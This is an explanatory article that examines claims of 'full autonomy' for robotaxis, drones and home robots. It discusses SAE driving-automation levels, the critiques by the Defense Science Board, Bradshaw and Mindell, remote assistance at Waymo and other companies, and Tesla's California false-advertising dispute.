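# Claims of full autonomy in robots and AI systems, and the debate over machines as tools or teammates

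## What "autonomous" means and what is in dispute

In everyday speech, an autonomous machine is one that works without a person operating it. Engineers, companies and journalists apply the word to drones, planetary rovers, driverless taxis and, more recently, AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools over many steps to pursue a goal someone has given them. Full autonomy is the stronger claim that a system can do its whole job with no human involvement while it operates. Critics of that claim come from robotics, the history of engineering and human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "autonomous", which people use to mean several different things.

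Robotaxis show the difficulty. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that this brought its "fully autonomous" service to 14 cities. Waymo also uses the phrase, and in a filing with California's utilities regulator it described "fully autonomous" miles as driverless ones. The driver's seat is empty, but people elsewhere are on call.

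On 12 January 2026, one of these cars came to a school bus in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Video showed that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car's software then sent a question to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. This account comes from preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blames a person in its headline, while the line below describes a remote assistance error and a "driverless vehicle".

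It is debatable whether that car was fully autonomous. It steered, braked and stopped with nobody at the wheel, but it relied on incorrect information from a person in Michigan. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares such exchanges to phoning a friend and holds that the driving software is in control of the vehicle at all times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the software can use or reject the advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that being "in charge" of the driving is not the same as performing all of it, so the company's wording leaves open whether the remote person does some of the driving.

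The other question is what the machine ought to be, if people and machines keep relying on each other in this way. A tool is a machine that people treat as the instrument of a person who directs it and answers for the result. A teammate is a machine that people treat as a member of a team, with its own role, shared goals and a duty to coordinate with the others. Either description can fit the Austin car. Someone who regards it as a tool will ask who was directing it and who answers for the car passing the bus, while someone who regards it as a teammate will ask why a car and an agent working on the same job settled on the wrong answer. Both are dealing with interdependence, a relation in which each party's work depends on what the other does, needs or signals.

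### The basic terms

"Automation" is a plainer word than "autonomy". *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, follows the Oxford English Dictionary in defining it as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labour. This definition covers both thermostats and robotaxis.

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for self-government, but how much it requires depends on who is using the word. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler separates a demanding sense from a milder one. In the demanding sense, an autonomous agent arrives at its own plan of life and revises it in the light of experience. The milder sense covers machines to which people hand significant control within some domain, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Commercial claims of autonomy, including those made for robotaxis, use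 the milder sense.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outsiders for important functions. SAE prefers to call systems with that dependence "cooperative". By that usage, the Austin car seems cooperative, at least while it waited for a reply, though someone could dispute how important the reply was to its functioning.

Four more terms recur in any discussion of these systems:

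- **Supervisory control** is an arrangement in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the actions. Waymo describes something looser, in which its agents do not watch the cars continuously and only answer requests. SAE's term for this is remote assistance: advice from a person elsewhere, after which the machine still does the driving.
- **Operating conditions** are the places, times, weather and situations for which a system's makers designed it. In driving the technical name is the "operational design domain". They can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.
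- **Fallback** is what the system does when it cannot continue.
- **Recovery** is everything needed to return to normal work after a failure, whoever does it.

Fallback and recovery are different but easy to confuse. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international edition of the same standard, gives the example of a driverless vehicle that suffers a failure in a city centre. It turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The vehicle has reached a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Its fallback is complete, but it is still stuck at the side of the road.

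A machine can have a faultless fallback and still be unable to recover by itself, so a person often has to get it moving again. When a Waymo car cannot go on, the company sends roadside staff, who unlock the doors and get in. An outsider may do the job instead. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into the front seat of a Waymo and, while in contact with the company, took nearly a minute to disengage the driving system and move the car to a parking garage.

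### Ability and permission

Even in its milder sense, autonomy covers two separate things, neither of which guarantees the other. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls them self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can do a task by its own abilities, much as the French use *autonome* for a person who can live independently. Self-directedness is how far people allow the machine to act without outside control, which is closer to what makes a region of a country "autonomous".

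Ability here always depends on the task and the setting. A home thermostat does well on both counts, as Bradshaw and colleagues point out, because its job is so small. The same thermostat could not cope outdoors in an Antarctic winter, though nothing inside it would have changed.

Picture a chart with self-sufficiency along the bottom and self-directedness up the side. Each corner has its own characteristic problem.

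A machine that is low on both is a burden because its operator has to do or direct nearly everything. Relieving operators of that work is a major reason for building more capable machines.

High ability combined with low permission leads to under-reliance, in which a machine could do the work but policy or habit prevents it. The early Mars rovers are the standard example. They had advanced capabilities for acting by themselves, but a sizeable team of engineers directed them closely because NASA did not fully trust those capabilities and a failure would have had serious consequences. This caution is understandable because nobody could go and repair the rovers, but it left some of their abilities unused.

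Over-trust is the reverse, giving a system wide permission when it has too little ability. A driver who dozes off while the car holds its lane and speed is over-trusting it. This may work for a long time, since a system can perform superbly in the conditions its designers had in mind, but it can fail badly when those conditions change.

Designers want their machines in the remaining corner, with high ability and wide permission, but people may not understand such a machine. If they cannot see what it is doing or why, or predict when it will finish, they cannot fit their own work around it. David Woods, who co-wrote the paper, calls this "strong silent automation". The problem is worst when something goes wrong and the machine does not respond to human direction either. More ability does not solve it, because people still lack the information they need to work with the machine.

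The Austin car is hard to place on the chart as a single point. It had wide permission, since nobody was watching it continuously. It could stop for the bus but apparently couldn't determine whether the bus's signals were on. Self-sufficiency can vary between parts of a job, even within a few seconds of driving.

### Two scales

Readers will often meet autonomy as a number on a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the older of the two common scales in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels and concerns who decides, who acts and who finds out. Later versions word some of the levels differently, but in substance the original runs as follows:

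1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
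7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

If a person says nothing, the machine does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

The SAE levels, 0 to 5, apply only to driving. They sort systems by who does which part of the driving and who takes over when the system cannot continue. Each level describes the feature in use, not the whole car, so one car may have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature.

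| Level and SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A "fallback-ready user", who becomes the driver | Limited |
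| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed but cannot recognise some events. The driver must therefore keep watching the road and take over immediately when necessary, without waiting for an alert. *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's role at the lower levels as "you drive, you monitor".

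At Level 3, the person who must take over is called the fallback-ready user. This person is usually in the driver's seat but may be elsewhere with a remote link. They need not supervise the driving, but they must respond to a request from the system to take over, and to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre even without a request. After a request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user then either drives on or brings the car to a safe stop. Some Level 3 systems can bring the car to a safe stop by themselves in some circumstances, but the level does not guarantee it.

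At Level 4 nobody has to take over. If the system fails or is about to leave its operating conditions, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition itself. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger while the system is running. A Level 4 motorway feature may prompt that passenger to resume driving where the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep, the car still stops safely.

Nobody has to take over at Level 5 either. The difference is that a Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage. It may still pull over until a white-out snowstorm passes, as a sensible driver would.

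Waymo's cars fit Level 4. The SAE standard lists ride-hailing within a fixed geographical boundary as an example of that level, and *Levels of Automation* (2023), from San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, describes the company's vehicles as striving for it. A Level 4 car can receive remote assistance as long as the system still does all the driving. But SAE calls Level 4 "high" automation and reserves "full" for Level 5. A company that calls its Level 4 service "fully autonomous" because nobody is at the wheel can therefore lead listeners who know the SAE names to imagine a car that can go anywhere. "Autonomous" alone is no clearer, because some people use it only for Level 5 and others for every level, as SAE International notes. Some US state laws have applied it to roughly Level 3 and above.

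## How to examine a claim of full autonomy

The words "fully autonomous" leave out most of what a passenger, a buyer or a regulator needs to know about a machine. Seven questions help to fill the gap:

1. Which task does the machine do?
2. Under which conditions can it do that task?
3. For how long can it go on before a person has to step in?
4. Who sets its goals?
5. Who may interrupt it?
6. Who recovers it when it stops or fails?
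7. Who answers for the result?

The question about the task comes first because anyone can make a claim of full autonomy true by choosing a small enough task. How long a machine can run without help also depends on the task and the conditions, so those must be specified before that question can be answered. The later questions are about how the machine still depends on people. A machine may run for weeks without help and still need someone to choose its goals or pull it out of a ditch.

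The questions draw on three works by critics of full autonomy: a report by US military advisers, an article by four researchers and a history of robotics. The works differ in what they can prove.

### The military advisers

A Defense Science Board task force told commanders in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". The board advises the US Secretary of Defense.

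The Pentagon had asked the task force how to use autonomy more aggressively, and the members concluded that the armed services were neglecting abilities that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, or returning to base after losing contact. They thought one obstacle was fear, because some military leaders heard "autonomy" and pictured computers taking uncontrolled action. The task force denied full autonomy partly to reassure them that people supervise every such system at some level and that its software contains the limits its designers chose.

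The task force counted a capability as autonomous if people delegate it to the machine. Drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, its members argued that a program is limited by the information it has, the time it has to compute, and the algorithms somebody gave it. On this view, someone always decided what to delegate and where the delegation stops, so it makes sense to ask who sets the goals and who may interrupt the machine.

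The task force gave evidence of what went wrong when buyers looked only at the vehicle. US wars had rushed unmanned systems into use. Troops often first learned to operate them in combat, and units added staff to work around the systems' limits. Most work on autonomy had focused on the routine middle of a mission, such as navigating along a planned route, and much less on launching, finishing or changing the plan. A drone could therefore fly its route without human input and still need several people before and after. The task force also linked more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire.

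The Defense Science Board task force finished gathering information in October 2011, so its account of what machines can do is long out of date, but what it says about the mistakes buyers make is less dated.

### The seven myths

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths* partly in response to that report. David Woods, one of the four authors, had also co-written work that the task force cited, so the two documents are closer to a single argument than to two independent findings. The article reasons from concepts and cases, not from experiments. Its seven myths are as follows:

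1. **Autonomy is one thing.** It is at least two, since a machine's ability and its permission to act can come apart. The authors add that only people decide how much authority a machine gets, and only people answer for the consequences.
2. **Levels of autonomy are a scientific basis for planning development.** The authors have seven objections to this, which come up below together with the case for levels.
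3. **Autonomy is a widget**, a part that a builder can fit to a machine. The authors argue that the word really describes how a machine, its work and its situation fit together. If the work or the situation changes, the autonomy may disappear although the machine is the same.
4. **Autonomous systems are autonomous.** No machine or person is competent at every task in every situation, while even a very simple machine can look autonomous if its job is narrow enough. The authors compare a US Navy SEAL, who seems highly autonomous but relies on a team, which in turn relies on the wider mission. They consider it dangerous to talk about autonomy without stating what one has assumed about the situation.
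5. **Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together.** NASA had a good reason to leave people out of its Remote Agent software for distant spacecraft, because signals from Earth would arrive too late in an emergency. The authors accept that case and some factory jobs too. But nearly all the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including military drones, undersea vehicles and disaster robots, had experts in crucial roles. A colleague who can do every task alone but cannot coordinate with anybody is a problem for a group whose goals keep shifting.
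6. **Machines simply replace or multiply human effort.** Automating part of a job changes the rest of it. The owner of a household robot may no longer do the chore, but has to set the goal and keep an eye on progress.
7. **Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.** The authors call it "barely possible" in the simple sense that people usually intend. As for desirability, they cite a "law of stretched systems" from Woods and Erik Hollnagel: when technology improves, organisations use the gain to work faster and harder, so the people involved do not get the relief they expected.

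The points about coordination and changed work are the strongest, because anyone can check them against a real deployment. The point that nothing is competent everywhere is true, but it needs no evidence about robots. The authors also expected even the brightest machines to remain narrow in their reasoning "for the foreseeable future". That was a 2013 forecast about technology, and the rest of the argument is stronger without it.

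### Mindell and the undersea robot

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached similar conclusions by studying history. His *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) describes three myths. The myth of linear progress is that people first do a job in person, then do it remotely through machines, and finally leave it to robots that need no people. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one. The myth of full autonomy is that robots can work entirely on their own, today or in the future.

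Mindell joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, as a junior engineer after a visit in 1988. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015), an excerpt from the book, describes the laboratory's robot Jason, which explored shipwrecks and hydrothermal vents while tethered to a ship by a long cable. Jason had only enough computing power to switch its lights and instruments, run its thrusters and do a little housekeeping. It could hold a constant depth "automatically", but a computer on the ship did the calculations.

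The people sat in a darkened control van on the ship's deck. A pilot flew the vehicle, Jason, while an engineer watched its systems and worked the cable winch. A navigator tracked the ship, Jason and a small camera sled on the cable, and could move the ship a few metres with one click. Another person logged the data and changed the videotapes. The chief scientist usually sat behind the pilot and directed the dive, and there was room for ten or twenty others. They talked constantly about what they were seeing. Mindell recalls that if someone bumped into your chair, you might believe for a moment that the robot had hit a rock.

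Mindell argues that this conversation, along with the pictures, gave the group a sense of being on the seafloor that crewed submarines could never replicate. This is good evidence against the myth of linear progress, because much of Jason's purpose was to let twenty people look through it together, so it was not a half-finished autonomous robot. The example doesn't help much in judging whether full autonomy is possible, since nobody claimed that Jason had it.

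In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, Mindell says the engineers of the Apollo guidance computer first imagined two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home. The astronauts ended up with a rich mix of instruments and controls. In his view, engineers repeatedly imagine full autonomy in the laboratory, then add human controls at critical moments when the system goes into the field.

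Mindell told MIT News that he was arguing from "40 years' worth of examples" rather than from first principles. That record is a reason to doubt a new claim of full autonomy, but it cannot prove that every future claim will fail. In 2015, Mindell also thought that total automation was not the logical endpoint for cars. Robotaxis now carry the public with nobody in the driver's seat, which is at least some evidence against that view, but the remote agents and roadside staff who support them fit it well.

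Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* suggests asking where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when. These questions are especially useful for robotaxis, because a "driverless" car has no one in the driver's seat but may still rely on people elsewhere.

### Ladders of autonomy

Like Bradshaw and colleagues, the task force wants engineers to stop planning around scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. It had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions of autonomy and on plans that treated each level as a milestone.

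One objection to giving a whole drone a single level of autonomy is that many tasks run at the same time. The drone may hold its course by itself while one person studies its video and another decides where it should go next. Each task has its own division of labour between people and machine, which may change during the flight.

The levels are also not truly ordered. A machine with little ability but wide permission is low in one respect and high in another. In driving, Level 3 may be harder to build well than Level 4, because a Level 3 car has to hand over control to somebody who has not been watching the road. SAE International has said since 2018 that its numbers name categories and do not rank merit or technical sophistication, but most people will read a scale from 0 to 5 as a ranking.

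The third difficulty is that a level number does not indicate the context in which a system operates. Developers have applied "Level 4" both to Waymo minivans on public roads in Arizona and to slow shuttles on a dedicated route at Heathrow Airport, though the two have little in common.

The remaining complaints from Bradshaw and colleagues are about design. Ladders treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and physical action, as interchangeable. They encourage designers to see simultaneous activities as a sequence of steps. They leave out teamwork and whether people can understand the machine, and they give software engineers little guidance. The Defense Science Board task force blamed ladders for brittle designs, in which engineers build the functions a level requires and extra staff then fill the gaps.

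It proposed that designers instead examine which thinking the person and the computer each do at every rank of command, how that division changes during a mission, and what each improvement makes worse elsewhere. For example, making a system more precise in familiar situations may make it more likely to fail in unfamiliar ones.

There is still a good case for using levels, rather than seven open questions, in law. After a crash, a police officer or an insurer needs to know whether the person in the driver's seat had a duty to watch the road. Under the SAE levels, that person has the duty at Level 2 but not from Level 3 up, which is roughly where some US state laws start to use the word "autonomous".

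Part of the criticism also does not apply to the SAE levels, because they classify a feature in use rather than a whole car. Even the task force accepted that Sheridan's scale began as a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, and it blamed later readers for turning the scale into a plan. Sheridan has since stressed that such scales are hard to turn into design tools.

Levels of automation seem defensible for assigning duties, but much less so for planning research or comparing products. Even then, someone has to check that the label matches how the car is operated on the road. Developers have described test cars as Level 4 while a safety driver sat in front and remained responsible. If the car needs that driver as a backup, it is at most Level 3 by SAE's definitions.

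### Three machines

The same seven questions have very different answers for a thermostat, a robotaxi and NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X.

| Question | Home thermostat | Waymo robotaxi (Level 4) | 1X NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep a room near a chosen temperature | Drive passengers to their destinations | Chores, from opening doors to laundry |
| Conditions | Indoors, with correct calibration | Waymo's service areas | The owner's home, except "no-go" zones |
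| Time before a person steps in | Often years | Until the car has a question or gets stuck | Until it meets a chore it does not know |
| Who sets the goals | The occupant | The passenger, within Waymo's limits | The owner |
| Who may interrupt | The occupant | Waymo, or police in contact with it | The owner |
| Who recovers it | The occupant or a repairer | Roadside staff, sometimes police | Probably the owner, who is on the spot |
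| Who answers for the result | The occupant, or the maker if it is defective | Disputed when a remote agent gives bad advice | Unclear when a remote operator is moving the arms |

The thermostat fits the label "fully autonomous" better than either of the others, although the robotaxi does something far harder and needs more help. The label therefore means little without the information in the first two rows.

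NEO is the hardest of the three to judge because its autonomy varies by chore. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises that the robot "works autonomously by default" and describes it as "built for full autonomy". The second phrase states an aim. Early buyers get what 1X calls "foundational autonomy", and they can schedule an "Expert" from the company for chores the robot does not know. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night.

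1X writes that its Experts "guide" the robot or "remotely supervise" it, which could mean anything from giving occasional advice to moving its arms. In remote assistance, the machine still acts for itself. In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls its movement, so it is closer to a tool. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* visited 1X in late 2025 and found NEO largely under the control of a person with a virtual-reality headset and controllers. She did not see it do anything autonomously, though the company shared a video of it opening a door by itself. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that NEO would do most things autonomously in 2026, though the quality might lag at first.

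The evidence from 2026 on 1X's NEO robot is mixed. In a press release about a new AI model, 1X said that NEO was starting to learn on its own and could now act across "countless scenarios". In July, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) relayed *WIRED*'s finding that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of the robot's new hands. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported that the robot was on sale for $20,000 but worked under an operator in a VR headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

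The magazine's summary may be as sweeping as the company's. Both could be partly right if NEO opens the door by itself and a person operates it remotely to fold the laundry. A buyer needs to know what share of ordinary chores NEO completes in ordinary homes without a remote operator. Neither demonstration videos nor the four-hour battery life on the product page can show this. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the company planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year.

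### Is the denial trivial?

If no soldier is fully autonomous, saying that a drone isn't either is hardly a criticism. The critics can seem to require competence at every task with no dependence on anybody, which nothing could achieve. A robotaxi and a radio-controlled toy both fail that standard, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

This objection succeeds against some of what the critics wrote, including the SEAL example from Bradshaw and colleagues and the Defense Science Board task force's statement that people supervise all systems "to some degree". That statement is so vague that a counterexample is hard to imagine. The industry does not dispute that autonomy has limits. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that "autonomy I think is always going to have some constraint on it". A year earlier, he had told conferences that fully self-driving cars had arrived.

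But the objection defeats only the trivial claim that everything depends on something, such as electricity, roads, a manufacturer, or somebody who wants the job done. The substantive claim is that a particular machine needs people *while it is operating*, often enough to matter. This is false of the thermostat and true of a NEO that does laundry under the control of a person in a headset. For a robotaxi, it depends on how often the car needs help and what kind. Mindell's control van and the extra military staff are evidence for the substantive claim, but the remark about soldiers supports only the trivial one.

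Whether a rate of human help matters depends on what you want to know. One request in a thousand hours may be negligible when calculating staff costs, but not if the request is about whether a school bus has its stop arms out. So it helps to ask both how often the machine needs a person and how much depends on the reply. A rough test is to imagine that nobody answers for an hour. The thermostat keeps working as before, and NEO leaves the laundry in the basket. A robotaxi with an unanswered question has to decide by itself or stop, and that choice affects its passengers and the traffic behind it.

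People can also disagree about what "while it is operating" covers. If a car has parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, the company might say it has finished operating, so the person who comes to collect it does not count. The passenger inside would probably disagree. The company is right if the task was to drive until something went wrong, but not if it was to take the passenger to the airport.

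### Tesla's names before a regulator

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged a claim of full autonomy when it challenged Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver-assistance features that need an alert person behind the wheel. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) traces the disputed marketing to May 2021. Tesla had also advertised a system designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV responded that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared, and still could not.

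The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. Neither argument is about whether the cars could do what the names suggest.

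An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's finding that the names were misleading and broke state law. But it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

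The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), published on 17 February, confirmed that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January, which steered owners towards the paid "Supervised" system.

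The DMV did not require Tesla to change how the cars drive, and it accepted the name "Full Self-Driving" with the word "Supervised" added. The new name makes clear that somebody has to watch the road, which the old name obscured, but buyers would still have to ask where the system works and how often a driver has to intervene.

Tesla contested the finding in a complaint dated 13 February 2026, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Tesla argues, among other things, that the department never proved that consumers were confused. According to ArcaMax, the company wants to regain the right to use both names.

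In a separate dispute over Tesla's self-driving claims, a federal appeals court on 16 October 2026 threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The order concerned whether customers could sue as a group, not whether the names were misleading. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to clarify the standard for such cases.

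## How to count the people behind a system

A driverless car can have many people supporting it, and some of their jobs weaken the claim that it is driverless more than others. Someone who tells the car which lane is closed does less of the driving than someone who steers it around the roadworks, and someone who vacuums the seats does none. A single total would be hard to interpret, so it helps to sort people by job before counting them.

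Seven companies described these jobs in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator, in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Tesla lets its remote staff do much more than advise. The table also includes Motional, a robotaxi developer.

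| What the person does | Example | Who or what controls the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | A Waymo agent confirms which lane the traffic cones close | The car's software |
| Approves or proposes a plan | A Motional agent approves the car's planned path or suggests another | The car's software |
| Moves a stopped vehicle | A Tesla operator nudges a car a short way forwards or backwards | Debatable |
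| Drives remotely | A Tesla operator takes direct control at up to 10 mph | The remote operator |
| Goes to the site | Waymo's roadside staff get in and drive the car away | The person in the car |
| Cleans and repairs | Depot workers prepare the car for its next passengers | Nobody, since the car is out of service |

The first two jobs are remote assistance and the fourth is remote driving, but the third is harder to classify. In its letter to Markey, Waymo denies having any people "who are able to start driving an AV remotely". It then describes a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road by prompting it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. That sounds a lot like slow remote driving. Waymo adds that nobody has used the tool outside training, so it doesn't affect a count of what people do now.

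### One request for help

A typical Waymo session goes roughly as follows, according to the company's letter and its earlier account of fleet response:

1. The car's software meets something ambiguous, such as cones in an unusual layout, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on.
2. The request goes to an agent who is free and holds Waymo's certification for that type of request.
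3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see what led up to the request.
4. The agent replies. The reply may be a simple answer, an instruction to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, a path for the car to consider.
5. The software checks the reply against what the sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, it put off a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter the path.
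6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

The software keeps driving, or keeps the car stopped, throughout a request to a human agent. Agents reply in "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before any agent answers. If the connection fails, the car finds somewhere to pull over.

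Motional's version starts more cautiously. Its car typically stops or slows to a crawl before the session and sends a proposed plan with the request. The agent might approve the plan or suggest, for example, two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. If that doesn't work, the car stays where it is and Motional may send somebody.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. Each letter contained 14 questions about remote staff, including where they work, what qualifications they need and how often they intervene. His staff sent follow-up questions and published the results in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The results rest on the companies' own answers, so they are better evidence of what companies will disclose than of how well remote assistance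 works. There were five findings:

1. Every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff help the cars.
2. Waymo is the only one that uses remote staff overseas.
3. Waymo is the only one where a substantial share of the remote staff hold no US driving licence. Its agents in the Philippines, about half the total, need a Philippine licence instead.
4. The delay on the connection between car and agent varies widely between companies.
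5. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin school bus incident casts doubt on this.

The refusals matter most because they leave the public unable to tell how much help the cars need. Markey asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

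Waymo called the data a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is "not material" to judging its software, since the car so often resolves the question by itself. That is a good reason not to judge Waymo by raw requests. But Markey also asked about input that changed the plan, which would have excluded requests the car resolved by itself, and Waymo didn't answer either part of his question.

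Motional came closest to giving a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6% because the cars have become better at changing lanes, but Motional did not give the total number of interactions. If the number of other requests stayed the same, the total fell by almost nine-tenths, but the share could also have shrunk because other kinds of request became more common.

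On delay, Markey's office published these one-way figures, in milliseconds. A dash means that it published none.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

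Markey's office treats the spread as a safety problem and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. At 30 mph a car covers about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250, so using an agent in the Philippines adds a metre or so. If the agent then spends five seconds reading the scene and replying, the car could travel 67 metres. For remote assistance, the agent's thinking time therefore matters far more than the agent's location. A remote driver, however, steers by an out-of-date picture, so even small delays matter. Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets staff drive its cars remotely, and it gave no delay figures.

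The findings about overseas staff are weaker evidence of danger than the report suggests. It is reasonable to want people who advise cars on American roads to have passed an American test. Waymo says it trains its Philippine agents in local US road rules and that a team based entirely in the US handles collisions and other complex emergencies. Neither side has provided error rates for overseas and US agents, which would be needed to settle the matter. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so working overseas doesn't explain that mistake.

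Markey's fifth finding is better supported. The companies' assurances mostly concern hazards that the sensors can detect, such as an object in the proposed path, and the software may well be good at avoiding those. But it cannot easily check a person's answer to a question it could not answer itself. The Austin car asked for help because it could not tell that the bus's signals were on. So even if the software controls the car at all times, as Waymo insists, it can still depend on a person to give the right answer.

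Waymo rejected a comparison between its agents and aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight for its whole duration, in a public reply published the same day as its letter. That difference supports the claim that nobody is secretly driving the cars, but it also means an agent won't notice a mistake unless the software has detected that something is unclear.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo withheld the number of requests, but it reported that as of 17 February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time. They supported a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

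That makes about 43 vehicles per agent. Having 70 agents on duty for all 168 hours of a week adds up to 11,760 agent-hours. Dividing the 4 million weekly miles by that total gives about 340 miles of driving per agent-hour.

These figures can be used to estimate the most help the agents could have given. If a session takes one minute and agents are busy half the time, each agent can handle 30 sessions an hour, so the staff could handle at most about one request every 11 miles. If a session takes 15 seconds and agents are still busy half the time, each can handle 120 sessions an hour, which raises the limit to about one request every 3 miles.

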